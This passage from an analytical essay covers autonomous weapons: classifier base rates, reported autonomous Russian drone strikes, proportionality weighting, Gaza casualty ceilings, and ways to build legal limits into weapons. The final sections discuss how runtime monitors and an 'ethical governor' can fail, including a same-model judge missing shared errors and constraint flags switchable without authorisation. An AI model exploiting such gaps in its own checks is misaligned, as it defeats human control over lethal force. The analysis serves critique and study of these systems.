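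The share of flags that are correct depends on the share of objects that are lawful targets ($r$), the share of lawful targets that the classifier flags (the detection rate, $d$), and the share of other objects that it flags (the false-alarm rate, $f$).

$$\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{r\,d}{r\,d + (1-r)\,f}$$

Here is the same classifier in four different places:

| Lawful targets among 1,000 objects | Right flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
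|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 16% |
| 1 | 0.95 | 49.95 | 2% |

The first row corresponds to a test set that is half tanks and half other vehicles. Results from that test set would poorly predict performance on a road where one vehicle in a hundred is a tank.

For 95% of the flags in the third row to be right, wrong flags would have to fall from 49.5 to 0.5. That requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.05%, a hundredth of what it was. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but it also lowers the detection rate. If a higher threshold cut false alarms to 0.5% and detections to 60%, the drone would flag six of the ten tanks and about five wrong objects, so nearly half its attacks would still be wrong.

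Requiring the machine to flag an object twice would remove most wrong flags if its errors were independent, but they rarely are. With independent errors, the example would give about 9 right flags and 2.5 wrong ones, so 78% would be right, and requiring a third flag would bring this to almost 99%. In practice, a van that resembles a missile launcher from the south still resembles one ten seconds later. A different angle or a different type of sensor helps more than repetition.

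Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, give some evidence on how errors repeat, although they tested general-purpose models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, not weapons. Their 544 questions are easy for people and come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly four times each, the average fell to 85.8%.

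If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time. The actual figure is much higher, which means that mistakes cluster on particular questions. A model that misreads a scene is likely to misread it again, so a second look by the same model helps less than the calculation above suggests.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped far less there than on text. The questions included counting objects and judging which of two things is in front, and a constraint about bystanders would need both skills. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already failed, and a drone's classifier is a much smaller program with a narrower task, so the results don't give an error rate for any weapon. They do show that a single accuracy figure can hide a weakness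 in the cases where a mistake would surprise people most.

The other remedy is to search only where nearly everything is a lawful target, which is one reason mission limits matter so much. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes an extreme case from about two years earlier, when ten autonomous drones attacked a field near Bakhmut in eastern Ukraine and killed at least two combatants. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead". In an attack like that, the classifier does little to protect civilians, whose safety depends on whether the people who chose the field were right about who was in it.

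### What an accuracy figure leaves out

A classifier's accuracy is the share of test items on which its output matches a label that people attached. If the labels record what kind of object is in the picture, accuracy measures how well the classifier recognises kinds of object, not how well it recognises their legal status, which can change while their appearance stays the same.

This is most serious for people, and not only for soldiers who surrender or are wounded. A farmer who joins an ambush is a lawful target while taking part in the fighting and regains protection after stopping. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, points out that Additional Protocol I defines a civilian only negatively, as someone who is not a combatant, which gives a programmer nothing to detect. (Noel Sharkey is a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield and a leading campaigner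 against autonomous weapons.)

More training data cannot supply information that the image lacks. Suppose that one in five men carrying rifles in a valley is a herder guarding a flock. A classifier that recognised "man with rifle" perfectly would still be wrong about legal status a fifth of the time if it treated them all as fighters. A correct label can also become wrong during the attack, so the machine has to keep checking for as long as it can still abort. A weapon that fixes its target early and then stops looking cannot do this.

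Objects that are military only because of their current use, like the bus that sometimes carries troops, raise the same problem. Unless states adopt the ICRC's proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature, people have to tell the robot how such objects are being used, and that information should expire after a set time.

Conditions also come to differ from the training data as seasons change, crews weld new armour onto their vehicles, and each side captures the other's equipment. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 report by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes one response. The Russian company Kronshtadt developed Mushtra-E, a system that retrains recognition software on footage from the user's own drones and then reinstalls it. This should keep the classifier current, but each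 retraining produces a new classifier, and the old accuracy figures don't apply to it. An armed force that retrains every week must either test every week or rely on results for software it no longer uses.

Finally, ordinary test images come from people who weren't trying to fool anyone, but in war the enemy adapts. An opponent who finds a weakness will keep using it, so the resulting errors may not average out over a campaign as random ones might. Sharkey noted that British teenagers could beat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets, and later Sharkey (2019) warned that an enemy might trick a robot into wrongful killing. The law permits camouflage and decoys, though it forbids fighters to pose as civilians in order to attack. If ten tanks are hidden among 40 convincing decoys, at most a fifth of the classifier's flags can be right. Hitting a decoy in an empty field wastes a weapon,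 but hitting one near a house may kill the people inside.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. The New York Times reported on 24 August that the drone had been operating without human control. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian news outlet, reports that Ukrainian experts believe an operator programs these drones to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station, where the software picks the final target by itself.

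Developers had reportedly trained this drone to recognise propane tanks. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that the drone failed to get round a building near the station and exploded before reaching its target. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that it hit a wall and scattered fragments over the area.

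The forensic evidence comes from this drone and others of the same model, the Molniya, that struck the city. Meduza lists the main findings:

- The drones carried video cameras but no antennas for communicating with an operator.
- The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which transmitted radio signals.
- The drones contained Nvidia Jetson Orin computers, civilian modules that cost a few hundred dollars.
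- The computer's data was unencrypted. It included terrain images for navigation and code that, according to the experts, showed which kinds of target the software had learned to attack.

The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody was steering by radio in the final seconds. An operator can also steer a drone through a fibre-optic cable, but none of these accounts mentions one. The code is evidence of what the software could select, but it doesn't show what the software selected that day.

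Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war, supplied most of this information. Reporters photographed the computers in two other drones, and Nvidia confirmed from the photographs that they were its products, but the wreckage of the fatal drone doesn't appear in the article. The drone was probably autonomous, since several kinds of evidence support that conclusion, but the account of its last seconds is less certain.

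If that account is correct, the drone failed to fly around a building, and a more accurate classifier would not have prevented that. Nothing in the reports suggests that the software mistook three people for a propane tank. The reports also don't mention a constraint that forbade an attack with people nearby, or a safe way to end the attack when the drone couldn't reach its target.

The more basic fault lies in what people told the machine to attack. If the drone had worked perfectly, it would have blown up a gas tank at a place where civilians stop for fuel. A petrol station is a civilian object unless its current use makes it a military one, for example because it fuels army vehicles. The published accounts don't establish whether this station did. The target profile, "propane tank", doesn't help to settle this, since a tank looks the same whether soldiers or civilians use the gas.

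Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", and concludes that existing law makes it hard to assign responsibility for the deaths. But the operators reportedly made a narrower choice by sending the drone to one particular station, so they could have checked beforehand how people used it and when it was busy. The duty to verify a target applied to the choice of station, even if nobody could verify the target of the drone's final dive.

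### What is known about the V2U

A drone's model is a poor guide to its decision rule. CSIS found that mass-produced Molniya drones didn't classify objects. An operator picked a target, and the software followed a patch of the image that contrasted with its background. Within months, investigators in Zaporizhzhia described Molniyas that chose targets by type.

The Russian V2U drone reportedly selects its own targets, but how independently it does so is harder to establish. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) reports that Ukrainian military intelligence called this ability the drone's key feature on 9 June 2025. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, noted that operators could also take manual control through a Ukrainian mobile SIM card. That same month, the Institute for the Study of War (2025) judged that drones with machine learning in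 general still needed an operator's guidance, for example to identify a target, and usually some communication.

Much of this disagreement may be due to the reports' dates. According to CSIS, V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained mobile-network modems, while those from October and November had no modem or other external link. The earlier and later reports may therefore both be right, since an operator could have controlled the earlier drones but not the later ones. Even so, CSIS says only that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. The lack of a modem shows that no operator could intervene, but it doesn't show how well the software chose targets.

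There is little evidence about that choice. The drone reportedly runs YOLOv5, a widely used image-recognition program that outputs a class and a confidence for each object it finds. CSIS says the drone recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". That is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which outputs class labels. No public source gives the drone's threshold or error rates.

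In the most worrying reported incident, in May 2025, seven V2Us are said to have left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked. CSIS treats this as autonomous target selection. But drones intercepted a month or more later still contained modems, so an operator may have redirected these seven.

It is also unclear how many civilians such drones have harmed. The April 2026 report mentions civilian casualties from the V2U, but The Insider quotes Bondar, who wrote that report, calling the July strike the first documented case of an autonomous Russian drone killing civilians. Both statements could be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or deaths that were less well documented.

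### Could machines distinguish better than soldiers?

Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010), gives several reasons why machines could eventually make fewer wrongful attacks than people do. One is that a robot doesn't need to protect itself. A frightened soldier who can't tell whether an approaching figure is armed may shoot, because waiting could be fatal. A commander can accept the loss of a robot, and so can set a higher threshold for it and have it hold fire until identification is more certain.

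Arkin also expects machines to have better sensors, combine more information and avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore whatever contradicts their expectations. Scenario fulfilment may have contributed to the USS Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. In the 2006 US Army survey that Arkin cites, 17% of soldiers and marines agreed that all non-combatants should be treated as insurgents, and about 10% reported mistreating non-combatants.

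Sharkey replies that a robot without fear still has to identify what it detects. Sensors might show that something is human but not much else, nobody has written a usable definition of a civilian in computer code, and machines lack the common sense and battlefield awareness to interpret what they detect. Sharkey also objects that Arkin's software assumed the recognition problem was solved, because it depended on information from systems that others had yet to develop.

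Arkin largely conceded this last point. In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, he lists target discrimination and the recognition of people out of the fight among the "profound technological challenges", expects success "not soon and not easily", and supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards. In a 2017 chapter for UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, he wrote that battlefield use of ethical software was "likely a decade or two away". The two therefore agreed that the machines of their day weren't good enough, but disagreed about whether later ones could be and whether to ban them before that was known.

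Sharkey was too pessimistic about some of the technology. In 2012, he thought that limited visual discrimination in narrow circumstances might arrive "within the next fifty years", but cheap drones now recognise types of vehicle. This progress has done much less to weaken the objection about legal status, because that objection concerns facts that aren't in the image.

Arkin's evidence has a different weakness, which is that the survey measured cruelty and attitudes, not how often soldiers misidentify people, so it gives no error rate to compare with a machine's. The argument from fear implies that drone pilots, who sit far from danger, should make few such mistakes, yet Arkin cites reports that blamed drone crews for civilian deaths in Afghanistan. A small attack drone also has little time to act, because its battery is running down and it cannot land to try again.

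A fair trial would show soldiers, remote operators and machines the same scenes, with lawful targets as rare as on real missions. In some scenes people would surrender, fall wounded or join the fighting partway through, and an opposing team would try to deceive all three groups. Researchers would compare wrongful attacks at the same rate of missed targets, because a participant that never shoots makes no wrongful attacks. They should also test a person using the machine's classifier as an aid, because that is often the realistic alternative to an autonomous weapon. No public trial of this kind exists. Armed forces would also need to publish how many attacks their autonomous weapons make, because an error rate can't be calculated from a list of known mistakes alone.

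Average accuracy alone wouldn't settle the matter. In *Humanity's First Exam*, individual people answered the original question from each group correctly 91% of the time, which is below the best models' single-try scores across all the variants. But Sharkey warns that a machine can go wrong "in a way that no human ever would". Every copy of a classifier also shares its weaknesses, so a software flaw could cause the same error in a thousand drones at once, whereas a soldier's misjudgement is usually limited to that soldier.

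Testing cannot resolve the moral part of the dispute. Sparrow, in *Robots and respect*, accepts that confining these weapons to narrow settings could make distinction much easier, but argues that "better than humans" is enough only for someone who judges weapons mainly by their consequences. The legal standard is also different, since an attack by a machine with a lower error rate than soldiers could still breach the duty of precautions if the machine had enough fuel to look again and didn't.

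## Weighing civilian harm against military advantage

Even when the target is lawful, Additional Protocol I forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". In a study for the ICRC, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck found that this rule is customary law in both international and civil wars, so it also binds states that never joined the treaty. The test is what an attacker could expect beforehand, so an attack that kills nobody by luck can still break the rule.

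An attacker who can choose between targets that offer a similar military advantage must also pick the one likely to endanger civilians least. Suppose an army can stop a supply convoy by destroying either of two bridges, one beside a school and the other in open country. It must choose the bridge in open country, and it can do so without judging how many civilian deaths stopping the convoy would justify. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how the law applies to cyber operations, stresses that attackers must take steps to reduce civilian harm even when the harm would not be excessive.

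These duties mostly require comparing one amount of harm with another, which a computer can do if its estimates are good, but proportionality requires comparing harm with military advantage.

### Estimating the harm

Armed forces call the first half of the task collateral damage estimation. In outline, analysts mark the area that a weapon could affect, list the homes and workplaces inside it, and estimate how many people will be there at that hour. They then check whether a different time or a smaller weapon would reduce the harm. For casualties, the result is a sum:

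$$c = \sum_i n_i\,p_i$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of civilians at place $i$ and $p_i$ is the chance that the attack kills or injures each of them. If ten people in a house each face a 15% chance and one person on the road faces a 50% chance, the expected number of casualties is 2.

An attack that will certainly kill two people has the same expected toll as one with a 1% chance of killing 200. Gillard (2018), in the Chatham House paper *Proportionality in the Conduct of Hostilities*, writes that less likely harm should carry less weight, but the law has no formula for how much less. A program that uses only the expected toll weights harm in direct proportion to its probability, which is one possible rule.

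The sum also includes harm only at the places somebody listed. If an attack on a power station shuts down a water purification plant and people fall ill, Gillard argues that their illness counts, as long as the attacker could have foreseen each step. The treaty requires the advantage to be "direct" but does not require this of the harm. Sanctions that prevent repairs increase the expected harm, and an attacker cannot subtract much for possible relief from aid agencies. Not all lawyers accept that such knock-on effects count, and experts drafting a manual on air and missile warfare could not agree on the question.

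A drone's camera images may be enough to count the people in a street, but they don't show that a cable supplies a water plant 10 kilometres away. People would have to give the machine a map of such connections and keep it up to date. They would also have to put a value on harm other than casualties. Gillard suggests, for example, that destroying homes should weigh more than destroying business premises, because it displaces people.

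### Advantage has no agreed unit

Parts of military advantage can be estimated too, such as the chance that a strike will destroy its target, but the value of destroying the target is much harder to estimate. Gillard does not count political gains or damage to civilian morale as military advantage. Gillard requires the advantage to be "identifiable and quantifiable", but accepts that nobody can measure either the advantage or the civilian harm with mathematical precision.

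Lawyers disagree about what counts as military advantage. Most of the *Tallinn Manual* experts refused to count preserving the attacker's own forces as an advantage in the situation they discussed. Yet *Information-Theoretic Aggregation of Ethical Attributes in Simulated-Command* (2025), a design for autonomous weapons, approximates military advantage with a score for "force protection". A programmer who picks a convenient measure may therefore settle a disputed legal question without noticing.

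### The proportionality step in Arkin's prototype

In 2009, Arkin's team demonstrated a program that checks a simulated aircraft's proposed attacks. Once an attack has passed the program's prohibitions, it goes through a search:

1. Start with the weapon most likely to destroy the target.
2. Go through the release positions that would destroy it, and discard any that break a prohibition, for example by damaging a hospital.
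3. Estimate the casualties and damage for each remaining position, and keep the lowest.
4. Compare that figure with the amount that a table allows for a target of this importance. If it is too high, try a less effective weapon. If no weapon is left, hold fire.

In one demonstration, the aircraft found an enemy convoy between a hospital, a block of flats and a parked taxi. The search produced an attack that spared both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

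A search can be good at reducing harm, but this one stops at the first weapon whose harm is acceptable. It could therefore miss a weaker weapon that would also work and hurt fewer people. An engineer could fix that by having the search compare all the weapons before choosing one.

The table in the last step poses a different kind of problem because it sets the program's limit on acceptable civilian harm.

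| Importance of the target | Most collateral damage allowed |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Low |
| 3 | Medium |
| 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

The team described these values as purely hypothetical. Somebody would still have to rate each target and decide where "low" ends. For a target of importance 5, the table allows every category of damage, so no attack on it could count as excessive, even though the law has no such exception for important targets.

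### Choosing a value for *k*

A small example shows what such a table leaves implicit. Suppose a commander has rated the advantage of two possible attacks on a common scale. Option A has an advantage of 10 and 2 expected civilian casualties. Option B has an advantage of 8 and 0.5 expected casualties. A program could score each attack as

$$\text{score} = \text{advantage} - k \times \text{expected casualties}$$

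where $k$ is the amount of advantage that would justify one casualty. A scores $10 - 2k$ and B scores $8 - 0.5k$, so A wins if $k$ is below about 1.33 and B wins if it is above that. If a negative score means that the harm is excessive, $k$ also determines whether either attack may go ahead.

| *k* | Score of A | Score of B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 7.75 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 6.5 | B, though A alone would pass |
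| 6 | −2 | 5 | B, and A is excessive |
| 20 | −30 | −2 | Neither |

Every row uses the same sensors and arithmetic. The law gives no value for $k$, so whoever sets it makes the moral decision, perhaps months before anyone knows who the casualties will be. The treaty's word "excessive" doesn't fix the value either. According to Gillard, the ICRC's original draft used "proportionate", but negotiators changed it because some states objected. Some writers use a ratio instead of a subtraction, as in *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law* (Zurek, Kwik and van Engers, 2023), but somebody has to set the ratio too.

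Fixing $k$ in law would not be enough without also controlling the advantage ratings. If a staff officer doubled every rating, A would win for any $k$ up to 2.67, which has the same effect as halving the value of a civilian life. The duty to choose the less harmful target adds another hidden number, which is how close two advantages must be to count as "similar". If 10 and 8 are close enough, the attacker must choose B even when $k$ is 0.5.

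In *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019) tested whether experts roughly agree on how much civilian harm a military advantage can justify. They surveyed 289 academics who study the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Each person read about an attack on an enemy's main headquarters and another on a fairly small air base, with no less deadly way to gain the same advantage. Participants then gave the highest number of civilian deaths they would accept.

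The academics and officers understood the principle. Most avoided the extreme answers, "none" and "almost any number", and they accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base. But their numbers varied widely. Among those who named a figure for the headquarters, the academics' median was 125 deaths, with the middle half of answers between 50 and 500. The officers' median was 50, with the middle half between 30 and 200.

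If the academics all valued the headquarters equally, a tenfold range in acceptable deaths means a tenfold range in the multiplier $k$, and half of them gave answers outside that range. Some of the spread probably comes from different views of the headquarters' value, and that value would be no easier to program than $k$. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan said of the multiplier, "Nobody can actually say what this number should be, this coefficient."

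Software doesn't make the number any easier to find. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of language models on military law, includes a question about an attack with 15 expected civilian deaths and a "significant" advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A model can answer correctly without determining whether 15 deaths would be excessive. In the force-protection design, the machine derives the weights by running simulated scenarios, but those weights presumably depend on which scenarios people gave it and how they scored them.

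### Fixed casualty ceilings

A ceiling on expected casualties does not require $k$ and is easy to program. Some ceilings have been stricter than the law. Gillard notes that NATO set a "zero civilian casualty allowance" for its air campaign in Libya. In Afghanistan, a 2010 directive required commanders to establish that no civilians were present before approving a strike, and prohibited the strike if they could not assess the risk.

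The ceilings reported from Gaza were much higher. +972 Magazine reported in April 2024 that the Israeli army had allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas operative marked by Lavender, a system that cross-references intelligence data. Its sources said the army had on several occasions accepted more than 100 deaths to kill one senior commander. They said it had previously allowed no civilian deaths in attacks on low-ranking militants.

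The New York Times reported similar numbers that December in *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley et al., 2024), which drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It reported that an order on 7 October 2023, the day of the Hamas attack, let mid-ranking officers endanger up to 20 people in each airstrike. Common Dreams, summarising the investigation, said an order the next day let strikes endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total.

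The Israeli army (IDF) denies acting unlawfully. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), it said it follows the rules of proportionality and does not strike when the expected collateral damage is excessive. It also told the Guardian that Lavender is simply a database and that analysts must verify each target independently. Country News reported that the army acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after the attack, but maintained that its methods had consistently been lawful.

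The ceilings very probably existed, because two investigations arrived at the figure of 20 and the army accepts that its rules changed, although Fortune could not verify the accounts of +972's unnamed sources. How officers used the ceilings is less certain. The magazine's sources said that officers applied the numbers without weighing each case, whereas the army's statement implies that someone did.

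*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) points out that the law requires each attack to satisfy proportionality. A fixed ceiling of 20 expected civilian deaths doesn't test this, because it would allow a strike on an army cook that is expected to kill 19 civilians and block a strike on a headquarters that is expected to kill 21. The ceiling is harmless if it can only stop attacks, since someone still has to judge the attacks below it. If it replaces that judgement, it permits up to 20 civilian deaths per target, whatever the target's military value.

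A ceiling on civilian deaths also implies a value for $k$, even if nobody wrote one down. The median officer in the experiment accepted 50 deaths to destroy an enemy's main headquarters. If acceptable deaths rise in proportion to a target's value, 20 deaths would be justified only for a target worth two-fifths of that headquarters. It is hard to believe that one junior fighter is worth that much. Ceilings can also change quickly. Tal Mimran, a former legal adviser to the army, told the NZ Herald that in 2014 the acceptable ratio was one civilian for a high-level militant.

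A ceiling on civilian deaths is only as reliable as the casualty estimate that officers compare with it. Nukta's *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*, a Reuters report on the Times investigation, reports that the army used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians. If a model predicts 10 deaths in a building that holds 40 people, a ceiling of 20 would allow the strike, which could kill all 40.

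### When the values change during an operation

Even a well-chosen $k$ can give the wrong answer if the other numbers are out of date. With $k$ set at 3, option A scores 4 at launch, so the attack is permissible. An hour later the enemy unit has retreated and destroying the target would gain almost nothing, so option A's advantage falls from 10 to 1 and its score falls to −5. If the drone has no radio link, it will attack using the old score. A soldier at the scene might notice the retreat, but the drone would need a rule that reduces the advantage over time or cancels the attack after a deadline.

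The law requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the civilian harm would be excessive. Gillard adds that attackers must do what is feasible to monitor the battlefield and update their assessments. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) note in a report for SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute, that the law leaves unclear how far in advance attackers may make an assessment. An early assessment is easier to defend for a warship than for a truck, whose military value may last only as long as its current journey.

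The military advantage of an attack can also depend on other attacks. Destroying one anti-aircraft battery may achieve little while three others still cover the same valley, but a great deal if all four are destroyed. Many states therefore assess the advantage of an attack "considered as a whole". Gillard insists that attackers must then add up the civilian harm over the same set of strikes. Otherwise, a program could weigh the advantage of opening the whole valley against the civilian casualties from a single strike.

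In the *Kupreškić* case, judges at the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia suggested that a series of attacks in the grey area of the law might together be unlawful. Gillard reports that this idea has found little support, and thinks such a series instead raises the question of whether the attacker took proper precautions.

Earlier damage still matters when judging the next attack, though, because it makes further damage more harmful. Suppose four transformers supply a town's water plant and any two can keep it running. Losing the first or second may harm hardly anyone, but losing the third cuts off the water. A machine that counts 0.5 expected casualties for every transformer would underestimate the harm from losing the third, perhaps by a factor of a hundred. It needs an up-to-date record of what everyone else, including the enemy, has destroyed.

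### Whether people can delegate the judgement

Boulanin and colleagues describe a group of states and experts who believe that no machine can make this judgement, because "excessive" requires a person to weigh values in context. In their view, the person who uses an autonomous weapon must judge proportionality before the attack. The *k* example partly supports them, since no sensor measures what a life is worth compared with a bridge, but a machine doesn't have to discover that number if a person supplies it. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) concluded that neither the academics nor the officers in its experiment reached reasonable agreement, which weakens any claim that people reliably find the right answer.

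The stronger reason to keep a person involved is that people can respond to facts nobody listed in advance. An officer who learns that a wedding has started in the house next door can reconsider, even if no rule mentions weddings. This argument is much weaker once the weapon is out of contact, because an assessment made beforehand cannot account for a wedding that starts later. The argument therefore counts more against long missions near civilians than against autonomous weapons in general.

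According to the SIPRI report, the United States, Britain, Russia and Australia regard the limits on autonomy mainly as a technical matter that depends on the target and the surroundings. Better technology could improve the estimate of $c$, the expected casualties. But it cannot produce $k$ unless somebody decides which past judgements the machine should copy, and the values of $k$ implied by the experts' answers span a tenfold range.

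A more cautious approach allows machines to attack only where expected civilian harm is close to zero. People who disagree widely about $k$ can then still agree on an attack. For example, if the military advantage is 10 and the expected civilian casualties are 0.01, the score is positive for any $k$ below 1,000. The policies in Libya and Afghanistan suggest that armed forces can accept such a limit, at least when they are not fighting for survival.

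It is hard to know that the harm really is close to nil. The force-protection design assumes a detector that finds 92% of non-combatants. With 25 civilians in the area, it would miss two on average, so failing to detect anyone is weak evidence that a place where people live is empty. Even at 0.01 expected casualties per attack, a thousand attacks would be expected to cause 10. The approach is most convincing where there are independent reasons to expect no civilians, as on the open sea, and where the target supplies nothing that civilians need. Its drawbacks are that an armed force gives up some lawful attacks and that an enemy may respond by moving closer to civilians.

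Others may reply that human judgement is no better defined, so a conservative preset limit would be good enough. A preset is consistent, and legislators can read and debate it. A limit of 30 deaths for a headquarters like the one in the experiment would be at least as strict as the answers of about three-quarters of the officers who named a number. For a state whose officers vary that much, such a limit could be an improvement.

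But a preset stays conservative only as long as the people in charge want it to. The Gaza orders reportedly raised the limits within hours of an attack, and one change to a shared setting could loosen the limits on every machine in a fleet at once. A preset is therefore much easier to justify as a cap on what a commander may approve than as a replacement for the commander's assessment.

After finding this disagreement, the experimenters proposed in a later article, *In Bello Proportionality*, that proportionality be understood through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character of the person who acts, rather than reduced to a number. Amichai Cohen, a law professor at the Israel Democracy Institute, wants to focus on how armed forces reach a decision and how they investigate civilian harm afterwards. Cohen's approach suits machines better, because investigators can compare the casualties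 a program predicted with those that occurred and correct its estimates, although this comparison cannot show that $k$ was wrong.

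## Building the limits into the machine

After people decide what a machine may attack and how much civilian harm they will accept, engineers have to make the machine keep to those limits. They can write the limits as explicit rules, train a system to follow them, or build a hybrid in which a trained system proposes actions and a separate program can veto them.

### Written rules, learned behaviour and hybrids

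Written rules are attractive mainly because people can inspect them. If a machine holds fire because a target lies outside the permitted area, an investigator can find the rule responsible, and a lawyer can object to that rule before anyone deploys the machine. Engineers can sometimes also prove that no sequence of events in a model of the machine leads to a forbidden action.

Written rules are limited because somebody has to think of each one in advance. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a 2006 rule-checker, written in formal logic, whose behaviour was hard to guarantee when there were even simple contradictions between its rules and the situation. Written rules can also be vulnerable to coding errors. Vanderelst and Winfield programmed a humanoid robot to predict the results of its actions every few seconds and to penalise any that would break Asimov's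 fictional laws of robotics. Nallur notes that one typing error could have reversed the robot's priorities.

Training works better where nobody can write the rule down. No programmer could list every arrangement of pixels that shows a person lying beside a wall, but a network can learn to detect most of them from examples. Training the decision to attack is riskier. In reinforcement learning, a system adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Suppose engineers give 10 points for destroying a target and deduct 100 for harming a civilian. The system will tend to learn to attack whenever the risk of harming a civilian is below 10%, and no lawyer will have approved that limit.

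Tests of general-purpose models show how unreliable learned restraint can be. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for certifying robots, reports results from ASIMOV-2.0, a Google DeepMind benchmark that includes safety instructions for particular robot bodies, such as limits on force. Every major model in the test, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, broke the constraints at least 30% of the time when it had to reason about the robot's body, physics and images together. Those models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a weapon would need to break its constraints far less often.

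DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has an unrelated programme, also called ASIMOV, meant to develop ways of measuring whether autonomous systems can follow military ethics. Little of its work appears to be public. The closest match is *REBAR* (2026), short for "Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness", which acknowledges DARPA funding but doesn't name the programme. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), which tests language models on military decisions, calls such benchmarks necessary but insufficient, partly because they cannot fully predict behaviour under real conditions.

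No one can guarantee that a learned system will comply every time. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) describes "behavioural contracts" that guarantee a minimum probability of compliance. If that minimum is 99.9%, 10,000 decisions could still include about ten breaches. The paper also describes checkers that block a forbidden action at the point where a model's output becomes a command. In this hybrid approach, a trained model handles perception and proposes actions, and written rules can veto them.

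Such a checker, or runtime monitor, needs a safe fallback when it rejects a proposal. *CoCoNav* (2026), a study of robots moving through crowds, notes that the guarantees of these designs depend on having one. A car whose monitor rejects a lane change still needs another safe path. A weapon can usually hold fire, but a ship that holds fire against an incoming missile may be hit.

Hybrid systems can still fail. *Adaptive Safety Filtering for Frozen ACC Policies via Conformal Residual Calibration* (2026) added a safety filter to a driving policy without changing the policy. In one analysis, 149 of 180 runs were safe, and a variant with different safety margins raised this to 170. Even the emergency fallback could leave the safety condition unmet.

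The checker must also be independent of what it checks. In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026), a language model planned simulated patrols at a checkpoint, and a "judge", the same model with a different prompt, reviewed its plans. For each command, the system retrieved only the three policies whose wording matched it best. If the relevant policy was worded differently, the planner would not receive it, and the judge probably wouldn't either. One model had a 100% success rate in these tests, but this doesn't show that the judge would catch a mistake that both the planner and the judge are prone to make.

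### The ethical governor

Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built a well-known early veto system in 2009. They called it the ethical governor, after James Watt's device for keeping a steam engine within safe limits. It sits between the software that chooses the robot's actions and the controls that carry them out, and checks every proposed use of lethal force.

The governor stores each constraint as a record. One record in the prototype concerns cultural property:

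| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Prohibition (the other type is an obligation) |
| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Ban on attacking cultural property, such as buildings for religion, art or science |
| Classification | The legal principle involved, used to order the checks |
| Logical form | The target is identified AND it is near a cultural landmark |

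The governor uses the descriptions to tell people why it blocked an attack, but the program acts on the logical form. In this record, the description protects the building, while the logical form forbids attacking anything near it, which is stricter than the law. The difference makes the machine more cautious here, but a reviewer who reads only the descriptions could approve a rule that the machine doesn't follow.

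Constraints from the law of war go into a long-term memory, and changing them requires a special "two-key" permission. The mission's rules of engagement go into a short-term memory, so new orders don't require changes to the legal constraints. Each constraint also has an on-off flag, which the designers intended partly for operator overrides. Unless the two-key protection also covers these flags, someone could switch off a legal constraint without that permission. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes a stricter arrangement in which rules of engagement are written as machine-checked clauses and enforced by hardware. Some clauses would need the approval of every designated officer.

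The governor considers an attack only while the robot has authority to use lethal force, a military need exists and someone has accepted responsibility. It then works through these steps:

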